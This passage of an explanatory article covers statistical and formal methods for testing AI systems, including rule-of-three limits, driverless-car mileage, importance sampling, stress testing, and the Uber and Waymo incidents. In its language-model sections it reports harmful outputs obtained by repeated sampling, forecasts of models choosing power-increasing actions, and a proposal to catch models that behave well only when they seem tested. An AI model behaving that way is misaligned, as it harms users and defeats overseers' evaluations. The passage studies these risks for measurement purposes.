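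Failed proofs can still be useful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) suggests examining each counterexample to see whether the tested model made a mistake or the generator produced a bad image. If the image is bad, the developer learns where the generator needs more training data. A successful proof doesn't reveal gaps in the generator, because a generator that never produces snowy images can't produce a snowy counterexample.

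### What the official guidance recommends

ISO/IEC 24029-2 requires engineers to specify the domain, the set of possible inputs, using clearly defined attributes. It recommends that these attributes be bounded and that the training data represent what the system will receive in use. A stability criterion, which checks whether the output stays the same, must apply throughout the domain, not just to a test set. The standard recommends such a criterion for any decision a neural network makes, including classification. It also covers how strongly the output responds to changes, which inputs matter most, and whether a system can reach a dangerous state, as in the runway example.

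This is sound advice, but the attributes are easiest to choose where engineers already understand the inputs. For example, a rule that rotating a photograph by up to 5 degrees must not change its label is precise enough to check, but a rule covering "any weather" is too vague.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) recommends using formal methods alongside physical testing to address edge cases that tests can't observe. If analysts can identify hazardous combinations of outputs, a proof may be able to show that the network never produces them.

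The guidebook also warns about network size and rounding. Its example of success is a network of 10,000 neurons, far smaller than a large language model. The 2026 competition included much larger networks, but the largest had 138 million parameters, while language models can have billions. Most proofs assume exact real numbers, but computers round them, often heavily in learned systems, so an output proved to be just inside a limit could fall just outside it on real hardware. The Department of Defense advises that testers need real expertise to use these methods themselves, and that those who review a developer's proofs must know the methods well enough to judge whether the developer applied them properly.

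## How much does a run of tests without failure prove?

Verification requires someone to specify the region of inputs to check, and nobody can specify everything a street may contain. Random sampling doesn't require this, because inputs picked at random from a system's actual use will include costumes, mattresses and other things that nobody listed, about as often as they occur. If the system runs on such a sample without failing, a team can calculate how often it could still fail.

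### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each input with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The team rules out every value of *p* that would have given a clean run less than a 5% chance. The highest value left satisfies

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

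*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability after n tests without failure is about 3/n. The limit is about 1% after 300 such tests, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. If one test fails, the 3 becomes about 4.7.

The limit applies to the average failure rate over all inputs, which rare inputs hardly affect. Suppose one input in five million shows a person in a mascot costume, and the detector always misses that person. Three million random tests have a 55% chance of including no mascots. The mascots add only 0.2 failures per million inputs, well within the limit of one per million. In general, *n* tests without failure cannot rule out that the system always fails on a kind of input that makes up less than 3/*n* of use.

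### What the formula requires

A run of tests without failure is good evidence of reliability only if the tests are a random sample from the operational profile, the system stays the same, and the test oracle notices every failure. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such conditions very demanding even for a target of one failure in a thousand (*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, 2024, revised June 2025).

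Boundary and stress tests don't meet the sampling condition, so a team can't add their passes to *n*. If a detector passes 3,000 foggy-night scenes, the limit of 0.1% applies only to foggy nights, and only if the scenes are a random sample of foggy nights. The formula gives no limit for boundary values that a tester picked by hand. Some methods sample rare failures more often and then correct for it, but the tester has to know how much more often the method drew each input.

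*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as evidence for a reliability claim only if they come from the same software version. Read strictly, this resets the test count *n* to zero after every retraining, which is a problem for any team that keeps improving its software. The rule is harsh but not absurd, given how differently D'Amour and colleagues' retrained models behaved under stress.

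An oracle that detects only half of all failures doubles the limit to 6/*n*. Even after the event, it can be hard to tell whether something was a failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that can override a car's planned movement. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have been unnecessary or it may have prevented a crash. Engineers have to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done, and the result depends on their simulation.

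Independence also holds only approximately "at best" for successive decisions by the same software, according to Salako and Muhammad. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, but a detector that misses a pedestrian in one picture will probably miss the same person in the next. Counting each picture as a separate test would therefore make the limit far too low.

A single limit on the failure probability can hide a weak spot. If three million random tests all pass and one in a thousand of them covers a foggy night, the limit is one in a million overall but one in a thousand for foggy nights. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore keeps a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, along with a measure of uncertainty. With the paper's usual setting, this measure is 2/(*n* + 2) after *n* observations, so it falls from 1 at the start to 0.2 after eight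 observations and 0.002 after 998. On a detector trained on street images, the method revealed local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single pooled estimate concealed. It still assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each combination and that the combinations cover everything that matters.

### How far must a car drive?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND Corporation, applied the formula to driverless cars by treating each mile as a test. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

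ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

That is the minimum, because it assumes nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died to estimate the rate to within 20%. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million injury-free miles would show that a fleet's injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

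*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that the models behind such billion-mile figures rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million miles, which come from the exact formula for a run without failures, and it hardly affects the 8.8 billion, because the Gaussian approximation is reasonable for 96 deaths.

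When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost exactly the distance in the formula, but it doesn't complete the demonstration, because the formula requires a run without deaths and Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on them.

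Waymo also pools the miles from many software releases. Its total rose from nearly 200 million in February 2026 to 271.3 million in June. At that pace, driving 275 million miles on one unchanged release would take about a year and a half. The roads also differ from the national average, since the analysis covers surface streets, not freeways, in cities with no appreciable snowfall.

For less rare events, the mileage is already strong evidence. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death. That 95% reduction implies about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. With three crashes in 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper confidence limit is about 2.9 per 100 million miles, compared with a rate of 21 for human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars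 crash less often than people*, an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile.

These are averages over the driving that Waymo's cars did. They provide a lot of evidence about common dangers, such as a car running a red light, but very little about something the fleet meets once in a hundred million miles.

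### How likely is the next scene to be new?

A team can also use a random sample to estimate how much it has not yet seen. Suppose people sort 10,000 randomly chosen street scenes into kinds, and 120 of the kinds occur exactly once. Take any scene out of the set and check whether its kind appears among the other 9,999. For 120 of the 10,000 scenes, it doesn't. The chance that the next scene will be of a new kind is therefore roughly

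120 ÷ 10,000 = 1.2%

This is the Good–Turing estimate. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on German naval codes during the Second World War. It also explains why, in Feldman's calculation, the share of training examples that were the only ones from their subpopulation matched the share of future inputs from subpopulations missing from the training data. Both were about 17%.

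Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the idea to fuzzing, in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test. He treats testing like the search for new species. A security researcher who has fuzzed a program for a week without finding a vulnerability can use this approach to estimate the remaining risk.

The "species" are usually pieces of code, and one input runs many of them, which can distort the estimate badly. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an imaginary example. After 99 runs, four pieces of code have run exactly once, so the estimate is 4%. The hundredth run enters a long, rarely used branch and raises that count to 1,021, so the estimate jumps to 10.21, even though a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one piece of code seen only once. There are three, which gives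 an estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of the older method's. A tester who relied on the older estimate would have wasted seven times as much time before deciding to stop.

In fuzzing, the estimate is a cautious upper bound on the risk. Lee and Böhme count an undiscovered bug as one more thing not yet seen, so the chance of finding a new bug can't exceed the chance of finding anything new. This reasoning doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector if inputs are grouped by kind of scene, because the detector may miss someone in a kind of scene it has processed a hundred times, or handle a new kind well. The 1.2% estimates the chance that the next scene is of a new kind, and the failure rate could be higher or lower.

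The estimate also depends on how people define the kinds of scene. If they sort the same 10,000 scenes only by light, weather, posture and distance, there are 81 possible kinds, and if three of them occur only once, the estimate is 0.03%. If they also record the street address, almost every scene is unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Both estimates are correct for the kinds used. A mascot in daylight would count as an ordinary daytime pedestrian under the four-factor scheme, so a low estimate doesn't mean that unlisted factors are rare. The estimate is most useful when people sort scenes by everything that could plausibly change the system's answer, but even then they can't use it to learn what the unseen scenes contain.

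### Why testing alone can't establish very low failure rates

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA and, separately, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London argued that some systems must be so reliable that no feasible amount of testing alone could show that they are reliable enough. They were writing about conventional software, and Bloomfield and Rushby make the same case for AI systems.

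If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and the tester knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failure is only about 50%. One way to derive this is to assume, before testing, that every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After *n* clean tests, the chance of *n* more is then (*n* + 1) ÷ (2*n* + 1), which is close to a half.

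In a passenger aircraft, failures that prevent safe flight and landing must occur no more than about once in a billion hours. Even for 50–50 odds, the tester would need about a billion hours without a failure, or 115,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century, and using the rule of three would triple these times. Bloomfield and Rushby think driverless cars may face similar demands, because the public is unlikely to accept cars that are only ten times safer than human drivers. For a car that must be a hundred times safer, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would rise to 27.5 billion.

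Regulators do certify aircraft, and the safety record justifies their confidence. They can do this because engineers study the design until they have good reason to believe that it contains few or no faults, and use a feasible amount of testing to support that belief. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is currently infeasible to understand learned components this well, because the components' inner workings are opaque. They would rather surround such components with simpler systems that engineers can check.

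This argument is convincing for failure rates near one in a billion. Testing is still useful for less demanding targets, and Waymo's injury figures are a good example of what large numbers of miles can establish.

### Counting what engineers already know

Kalra and Paddock's calculation ignores anything known about a car before its first mile. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues, 2020) takes prior knowledge into account through conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor states how likely every possible failure rate is, then updates these probabilities with test results. With few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the starting probabilities, which people often choose for mathematical convenience. In the conservative version, the assessor states only what they can defend, and the method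 then uses the least favourable starting probabilities consistent with it.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident, before any road tests, that their car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. They want to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as one. In the least favourable case, the 90% sits exactly at the hundredfold target, and the other 10% sits just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1. Each clean mile shifts them slightly, and the number of miles needed is

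*n* = ln(19 × (1 − *θ*) ÷ *θ*) ÷ (*p* − *ε*)

where *θ* is the prior confidence, *p* the human death rate per mile and *ε* a hundredth of it. Zhao and colleagues give the results for 10% and 90%, and the other two rows follow from the formula.

| Prior confidence in the hundredfold target | Miles needed without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
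| 95% | 0 |

Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles correspond to a prior confidence of about 50%, though by "95% confidence" they mean that a worse car would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean run. In the Bayesian version, it means a 95% probability that the car is good enough. The last row shows how much the starting belief matters, since an assessor who is already 95% confident that the car meets the stricter target needs no road tests to accept that it meets the weaker one.

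A single death changes the result substantially. The conservative method then requires 3.9 billion miles to support a limit of about four deaths per billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence. A standard Bayesian calculation that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand requires 1.15 billion. The conservative method is stricter here because the 90% may have been confidence that the car was almost perfect, which a death makes very implausible.

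Software updates also require more driving. Suppose one version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and engineers are 99% confident that the next version is no worse. The new version needs about 19 million miles without a death. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than the first version did, because the engineers have replaced a strong belief that the car meets the safety target with a weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car moves to a new city. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) takes a related approach and counts only part of the earlier driving as evidence about the new place.

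Bloomfield and Rushby accept the conservative method for systems that engineers have examined thoroughly. They say that, given strong prior confidence, *n* hours without failure make another *n* × 10 failure-free hours likely. A developer can therefore proceed in stages. If the first year of service will involve 100,000 hours of operation, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough to begin, and each year without failure supports operating for the next. They concede that early users bear more risk than later ones. The plan also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, and new software or unfamiliar streets could make that assumption false.

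The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad show that conservative methods can give dangerously optimistic answers when a log records that a safety monitor failed but not how, for example without distinguishing unnecessary braking from a missed hazard. Making cautious assumptions about the missing detail may not correct for this.

It is harder to say where the 90% should come from. One of Zhao's co-authors defended the approach in December 2025 in the thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* on a system-safety mailing list. He or she argued that nobody would develop a vehicle without "abundant precautions" to support confidence in its safety. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of the confidence could come from a simple backup system, such as one that stops the car safely without machine learning. Engineers can verify such a system by established methods and look up how often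 similar ones later proved faulty.

Boundary tests, stress tests and proofs about the network can also contribute to the prior, although they can't be used in the rule of three. But turning a hundred passed fog tests into a percentage takes judgement, and the required distance is sensitive to that judgement. Lowering the prior confidence from 90% to 80% more than doubles the distance, from 69 million to 144 million miles.

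## Can testing be steered towards rare failures?

Most random tests use inputs that the system handles well. A tester can find failures much sooner by choosing harder inputs, but the share of tests that fail is then far higher than the failure rate in use. Importance sampling corrects for this difference. The tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each result by the input's probability in real use divided by its probability in the test distribution.

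### Weighting the results

For an input *x*, let *p*(*x*) be its probability in the operational profile and *q*(*x*) its probability in the steered tests. Its weight is *p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*). After *n* tests, the estimated failure probability is

(sum of the weights of all failed tests) ÷ *n*

Suppose 10,000 steered tests produce 1,000 failures with an average weight of 0.00001. The estimated failure rate is 1,000 × 0.00001 ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. At that rate, random testing would need about a billion tests to produce as many failures. Even to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, random testing would need three million tests without a failure, by the rule of three.

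Such an estimate can look precise and still be badly wrong. Suppose one street scene in 100,000 shows a distant person lying down on a foggy night, and a tester uses only such scenes, chosen at random. Each has a weight of 0.00001. If the detector misses the person in 1,000 of 10,000 scenes, the estimate is again one failure per million, and chance would shift it by only about 3%. But suppose low sun shines into the camera in one scene in 10,000, and the detector also fails in a tenth of those. These scenes add ten failures per million, so the true rate is 11 times the estimate, and more foggy-night tests would never reveal it.

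Including a few low-sun scenes hardly helps. If one test in 100,000 shows low sun, each of these scenes has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.00001 = 10. In 99 out of 100 runs of 10,000 tests, no low-sun failure occurs and the estimate stays near one per million. In the remaining run, a single failure raises it to about 1,000 per million. The average over many runs is correct, but a team that does only one run will almost certainly get far too low an estimate.

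A common safeguard is to draw some tests from the operational profile. If half the tests come from it, no weight can exceed 2, so a single failure can't distort the estimate as much. But that half finds low-sun failures no faster than ordinary random testing. To gain from importance sampling, the tester needs a rough idea of where all the important failures are.

### Finding the most probable failure

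A program can help to find rare failures. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) search for failures in simulations of systems that act over time, such as aircraft and cars. Some failure is almost always possible. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the lane at the last moment. The researchers therefore look for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure, rather than for extreme conditions.

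The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. Here the program controls what chance would normally decide, such as the wind or the other pilots' manoeuvres. At each step, its reward is the logarithm of the probability of the event it chose. If the simulation ends without a failure, the program receives a penalty that grows with the distance by which the aircraft missed each other.

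Adding the logarithms of probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so the most probable failure has the highest total. For example, three events with a probability of 0.1 each give ln 0.001 ≈ −6.9. Two events with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 0.001 give ln 0.00025 ≈ −8.3. If both sequences end in a collision, the program ranks the first higher.

The program doesn't need access to the system's inner workings. It picks the seeds for the simulator's random number generator and can return to any earlier moment by replaying the same seeds. It then devotes more attempts to the sequences that have scored well, while still trying new ones.

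Lee and colleagues used this search on prototypes of ACAS X, the family of collision-avoidance systems that includes ACAS Xu. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a comparison on two-aircraft encounters with equal computing time, random simulation found none. The aircraft started in positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the program then chose events to make it worse, so the 18% is not a failure rate.

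The details of the failures were more useful than the number of them. In some encounters, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction. In others, three aircraft exchanged conflicting messages in pairs and all received the same instruction, so they drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers knew of this problem and were working on it.

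Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X in parallel with its predecessor, TCAS, and rewarded the program for making only one of them fail. They searched from 2,700 starting positions for each kind of failure and found 28 that only ACAS X had and 39 that only TCAS had. Developers of learned systems could use the same method to compare a retrained model with the previous version.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable failure. It doesn't estimate the overall failure probability, because many less probable failures may together contribute more to that total. If a search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. The most probable failure may also not be the worst, so *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) rewards severity as well as likelihood.

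### Speeding up road tests

Most of the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation would be uneventful. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) shorten such tests in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by training the simulated cars around the vehicle being tested. These cars mostly behave like those in recorded traffic, but make dangerous manoeuvres more often at critical moments. Importance weights then correct the crash rate for the extra danger. If real drivers cut in dangerously at one opportunity in 10,000 and the trained cars do so at one in two, a crash that follows has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002.

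These weights multiply over a drive. If the trained cars behaved unusually at every moment, the weight would be a product of thousands of ratios, and the estimate would vary too much to be useful. Feng and colleagues therefore change the traffic's behaviour only at critical moments, and at all other moments the ratio is 1. They also leave uneventful moments out of the training data. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, this removes the long periods when everyone behaves as expected but keeps moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light.

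Feng and colleagues report that their method evaluates a vehicle 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tried it with a real automated car on highway and urban tracks, using augmented reality to add simulated traffic. If the same speed-up applied to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, between 2,750 and 275,000 miles would be enough. Because the traffic would still be simulated, the result would be only as realistic as the simulated drivers.

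The designers also need to know which moments are dangerous for a vehicle they haven't tested yet, so they use a stand-in model of it. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) warns that the method loses much of its efficiency if the real vehicle behaves differently from the model, and combines several stand-ins to reduce the problem. As with the low-sun problem, the traffic may rarely create the situations in which only the real vehicle fails.

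### Language-model outputs too rare to sample

A chatbot that answers a billion messages a day will show a one-in-a-billion behaviour about once a day. Developers can't run billions of tests before each release, so researchers have tried to estimate the probability of such rare behaviours from far fewer tests.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how likely a model is to choose a particular next token on random input. They used three small language models and eight kinds of input, such as strings of Python code fragments. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so random sampling would usually miss the selected token.

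They compared two approaches:

- **Importance sampling.** One version makes input tokens more common if they tend to raise the target token's score, treating each position separately. The other changes one token at a time but scores the whole input, so it can find combinations.
- **Extrapolation from the model's internal values.** The better version splits the internal values from each run into two parts and recombines the parts from different runs. This turns 65,000 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, but assumes that the two parts are independent.

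Importance sampling gave the best results, and the version that can find combinations of tokens did better than the simpler version on the larger models. Wu and Hilton explain that the simpler version may miss the cause when the target token appears only if the last two input tokens are identical, because no single token in either position is responsible.

They still think extrapolation could be useful, because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event. For a program that scrambles its input like a secure hash function, finding one is practically impossible, but estimating the probability is easy because the outputs behave like random numbers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) develops estimates that need no samples, though only for simple networks with random weights.

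A later test was less favourable to importance sampling. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as exactly zero, while the extrapolation method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias, but its errors varied more from token to token. They conclude that the best choice depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, since a developer who fears missing a danger may prefer estimates that are too high.

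Even the "true" values are uncertain for events this rare. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its estimated probability has a standard error of about 48%.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply the same idea to commercial models whose inner workings they can't see. One behaviour they studied was generating at least 20,000 tokens in response to a short prompt, which wastes computing power. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the stages were:

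| Stage | Length reached | Share of the current sample |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 878 tokens | 10% |
| 2 | 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 3 | 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 4 | 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

After each of the first three stages, Eshra and colleagues keep the prompts with the longest responses, make small random changes to them and retain the changed prompts that still reach the required length. Multiplying the shares from the four stages gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. This took 3,700 runs, and random sampling would have produced about one response of the target length in the same number. For GPT-5.4 at its highest setting, the estimate was one in 76. They checked the method against random sampling in four cases with open models, and the average estimates agreed. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

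These methods estimate how often a behaviour occurs across different prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead keep the prompt fixed and ask how often the model's random choice of words leads to a harmful answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests. It gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when each was sent once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when each was sent 10,000 times.

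To avoid so many repetitions, researchers sample from a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original is to give it. The copy must be able to produce every answer the original can. This method matched the results of 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. But the comparison left out requests for which the ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it can't confirm estimates far below one in 10,000. Another language model judged which answers were harmful, so its mistakes carry over into the estimates.

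Small changes in wording had large effects on the estimate. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it was about one in seven million for the original wording and one in 700 for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

### Forecasting from a small evaluation

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such differences between prompts to predict what will happen with many more prompts. They measure the probability that each prompt in a small evaluation produces the unwanted behaviour, then look at how the highest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts.

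Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a probability of at least 10<sup>−4</sup>, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10<sup>−3</sup>. With ten times as many prompts, the size of the exponent has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. The forecast assumes that every further tenfold increase has the same effect:

| Number of prompts | Highest probability to expect | Basis |
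| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10<sup>−4</sup> = 0.01% | measured |
| 1,000 | 10<sup>−3</sup> = 0.1% | measured |
| 10,000 | 10<sup>−2.25</sup> ≈ 0.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10<sup>−1.69</sup> ≈ 2% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues plot −ln(−ln *p*) against the logarithm of the number of prompts and fit a straight line through the ten highest results. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line but doesn't guarantee one.

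They tested this on Claude models, with behaviours such as giving out dangerous chemical information and choosing actions that would increase the model's power. For the dangerous information, they used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of getting it from any single prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten and was too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method.

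Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the method correctly predicted three times out of four whether any prompt would exceed a probability of 50%.

Angell and colleagues later combined forecasting with their own estimates. They divided 7,725 reworded requests at random and used 30% to predict the highest risk among the other 70%. The predictions were reliable, but this was an easier test because the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies the forecasting method outside language models and trains AI agents so that their results on a few tasks better predict their worst results on many.

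Jones and colleagues tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude. A developer who evaluates 1,000 prompts and expects a billion from users has to extrapolate across six. Jones and colleagues also drew the prompts they forecast from and the prompts they checked the forecasts against from the same source, whereas real users may change what they ask once they learn what a model can do.

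### Inputs with probability zero

All these estimates depend on *p*(*x*), a chosen model of the inputs that can occur, and changing that model can change the estimates greatly. Eshra and colleagues used a small language model to turn random numbers into prompts, and tried different small models for this step. The estimated probability that Qwen3.8-27B would fall into extreme repetition was 5% with one and 0.09% with another. They therefore describe their figures as useful for comparing models under the same conditions, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation uses more realistic prompts, but Eshra and colleagues note that its estimates are less precise when the behaviour is very rare.

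An unlisted factor has probability zero in the model, so steering can't make up for leaving it out. If the simulated pedestrians never wear costumes, a search for the most probable failure will never find the mascot. A tester might add one by hand and see the detector miss it, but the failure's weight would be 0 ÷ *q*(*x*) = 0, so it would add nothing to the estimate. In Lee and colleagues' aircraft simulations, the sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed instructions after a fixed delay. Their search could not have found a collision caused by a wrong altitude reading or by a pilot who kept ignoring the advice.

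Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution that gives every possible input some probability, to detect a model that behaves well only when it seems to be under test. This is conceivable for text, because every message is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, but nobody has a comparable vocabulary for building every possible street scene. An estimated failure probability above zero would show that the failure is possible, but not how often it would occur in deployment, because the distribution's probabilities would be largely arbitrary.

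## What protects people when an untested input arrives in service?

Testers can only run cases they think of or draw at random, and a car on public roads will eventually meet others. The outcome then depends on the safeguards around the learned system, such as a backup brake or a person who can take over. A fairly ordinary test could have included the conditions behind each of the following driverless-car incidents before it happened. They don't establish what was missing from the training data.

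### A pedestrian pushing a bicycle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a timeline of the software's conclusions. These are the main changes:

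| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough for the car to stop. But whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never identified that she was walking across the road. Within Uber's own braking limits, a car at that speed needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 2.1 seconds if it doesn't brake. By the time the software detected the emergency, only braking harder than those limits allowed could have prevented the crash. Uber had added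 a one-second delay before braking because of concerns about false alarms, and after that delay the software planned only a gradual slowdown.

The NTSB found that the design did not account for pedestrians who cross away from crosswalks. Crossing place was therefore an unlisted factor, at least for the part of the software that predicted movement. A combination test could easily have included this scene if someone had listed crossing place and whether the person was pushing something. Boundary and stress tests would have been less likely to reveal the fault, because the road was dry and lit, and radar and lidar had detected the pedestrian despite the darkness. The test would also have had to run for several seconds, since a single image can't show that the software discards an object's past positions.

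### Many dark traffic lights at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Before crossing, a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer.

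In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that these requests began to rise well above their usual volume at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions. The company suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and in over 96% of them the car eventually drove on by itself.

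A backlog of this kind can appear suddenly. Suppose remote workers can answer 60 requests a minute. They would keep up in a test at 50 a minute, so the test would give little warning of what happens at 80. At that rate, the backlog grows by 20 requests a minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait ten minutes.

The untested input was probably an extreme value of a known factor, the number of cars requesting help at once. An ordinary stress test of the remote-help service could have included it, unlike a test of one car at one dark signal. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

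A realistic stress test would also have to include the wider effects of the delay. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's account of a hearing, the surge slowed answers on the hotline for emergency services. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent. At a regulatory conference covered in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo's representative said that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances".

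### Closed freeway lanes

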